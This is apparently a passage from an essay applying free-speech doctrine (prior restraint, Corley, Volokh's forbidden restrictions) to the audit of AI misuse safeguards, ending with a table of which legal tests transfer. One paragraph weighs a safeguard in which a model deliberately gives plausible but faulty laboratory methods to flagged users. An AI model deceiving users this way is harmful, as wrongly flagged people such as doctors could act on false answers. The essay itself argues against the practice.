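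Mark and Scher treat *United States v. The Progressive* as a rare example of a court banning publication in advance. It shows that free speech law can sometimes allow courts to act before a catastrophe happens, but it is weak precedent because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with the sources for the bomb's development, and no higher court decided it. The ban on the magazine protected very little once the newspaper had printed the material, which illustrates why an auditor must ask what attackers can get elsewhere.

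The judge in that case had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do. An AI developer has similar evidence of what pandemics do, but not of how much its model would help someone cause one. Courts may defer to a government's national security forecasts, but Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for banning publication in advance because of speculative risks, even existential ones.

An auditor may never get the kind of record that a court expects. If nobody carries out a biological attack, the safeguard may have worked, or nobody may have tried. The auditor has to rely on more frequent events, such as testers getting past the classifier, trials comparing people working with and without the model, and confirmed attempts at misuse. If the developer expects a trial to show uplift and it does not, that result should count against renewing the block, even though it cannot prove there is no danger.

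The analogy with free speech is also weaker because many users lose practical help rather than information. Lyons describes *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, in which a court accepted that computer code was speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny to a law against software that broke the copy protection on DVDs. The law targeted what the code did, not what it communicated. According to Paradis, courts have also given governments more freedom to restrict instructions for making illegal drugs or evading taxes.

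An AI model can explain a software flaw to a network administrator, or it can find the flaw, write the repair and install it. A safeguard that blocks only the second service restricts very little speech, but it may leave the administrator with an extra day of work. An auditor who copied the legal tests exactly would give that extra work too little weight. She should report the restriction on speech and the extra work separately, because a court reviewing a government order might treat them differently.

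Practical help is also more dangerous than an explanation, because a model can carry out much of an attack itself. A developer could therefore have good reason to block practical help for unverified users and leave explanations available to everyone.

### Restrictions that are wrong however narrow they are

In *Freedom of Speech, Permissible Tailoring and Transcending Strict Scrutiny*, Volokh (1996) argues that a restriction can be unacceptable even if it works, reaches no further than necessary and does more good than harm. All the tests so far assume that such a restriction is acceptable.

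In the essay's hypothetical, the United States is fighting a slow war that it is likely to win. An election is coming, and Congress fears a candidate will promise the enemy milder peace terms. The enemy would then keep fighting until the election, hoping this candidate wins, and thousands of people might die. Congress therefore forbids candidates from saying they would offer milder terms than the current administration.

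This law is clearly unconstitutional, since voters in a democracy are entitled to hear about such a choice before they make it. Yet it seems to pass strict scrutiny. Saving lives is a compelling purpose, and the law would probably serve it. The law is not too broad, because every promise it forbids could encourage the enemy. No milder measure would work as well, because members of Congress cannot credibly promise that a new president will stay tough.

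Volokh makes a similar argument about a ban on praising rioters. Such praise may well make future riots more likely, and better arguments might not undo the harm, but the government still cannot ban it.

Some readers replied that narrow tailoring already balances harms and benefits. Volokh answers that the Supreme Court does not describe its test that way, and that a hidden balancing step would end up deciding the cases. He suggests asking openly whether a restriction is of a forbidden kind, but prefers firm rules with stated exceptions.

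The proposed audit makes weighing an open, separate step, but that does not solve the problem. An auditor who compared thousands of lives with a few campaign promises would probably approve the wartime law. She would make the same mistake about a model if a developer removed its ability to criticize a government's response to a pandemic. If criticism made people less willing to follow health advice, trials confirmed the effect, and no narrower removal worked as well, the removal could pass every step. It would still be wrong to stop people from getting help with an argument against their government.

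A harder example is a developer who has the model deliberately answer dangerous-looking requests with a convincing but faulty laboratory method. An attacker might waste months on it and would have trouble probing a safeguard they couldn't see. By the audit's measures, this could offer more protection than an honest refusal. But if the classifier wrongly flagged a doctor, the doctor might use the false answer to treat a patient. Falling back to a weaker model avoids this problem, as long as that model answers as well as it can and the user knows which model replied.

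The audit therefore needs a short list of forbidden restrictions, which the auditor checks before measuring anything. Removing a political viewpoint and deliberately deceiving users who may be legitimate are good candidates. A developer could object that no rule should be absolute when millions of lives are at risk. The objection has little force for viewpoints, because a developer can block instructions for making a virus without suppressing a political opinion. It has more force for false answers, so the developer could write a narrow exception in advance, for instance for an account that investigators have already tied to an attack, instead of inventing one when a classifier raises an alarm.

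### Which tests transfer

The table sorts the legal tests by how well they suit an audit of a model. The changes are proposals.

| Legal test | Does it transfer? | Use in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is real and the rule reduces it | Intact | Test uplift and the effect of the removal |
| Underinclusiveness | Intact | Check what attackers can get from other tools |
| Proportionality's final weighing | Intact, after a check for forbidden restrictions | Compare the remaining loss with the protection |
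| Fair notice | With changes | Publish the hazard specification and error rates, but let an auditor examine the exact boundary in confidence |
| Overbreadth | With changes | Count wrongful blocks, then narrow the safeguard instead of abolishing it |
| Least restrictive means | With changes | Set a tolerance in advance and use testers who adapt |
| *Freedman*'s burden of proof and deadlines | With changes | Count a late appeal as a wrongful block, but do not release the answer automatically |
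| Volokh's forbidden restrictions, a scholar's proposal | With changes | Keep a short list, with any exceptions written in advance |
| Stricter review for rules based on content | No | Almost every removal depends on content, so set the level of review by severity, breadth and reversibility |
| The presumption against restraint in advance | No | A safeguard has to act before the model answers |
| The limit to government action | No, for voluntary removals | Rely on the developer's commitments and human rights standards |
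| Correction by a court after the rule takes effect | No, for published weights | Finish the strictest review before release |
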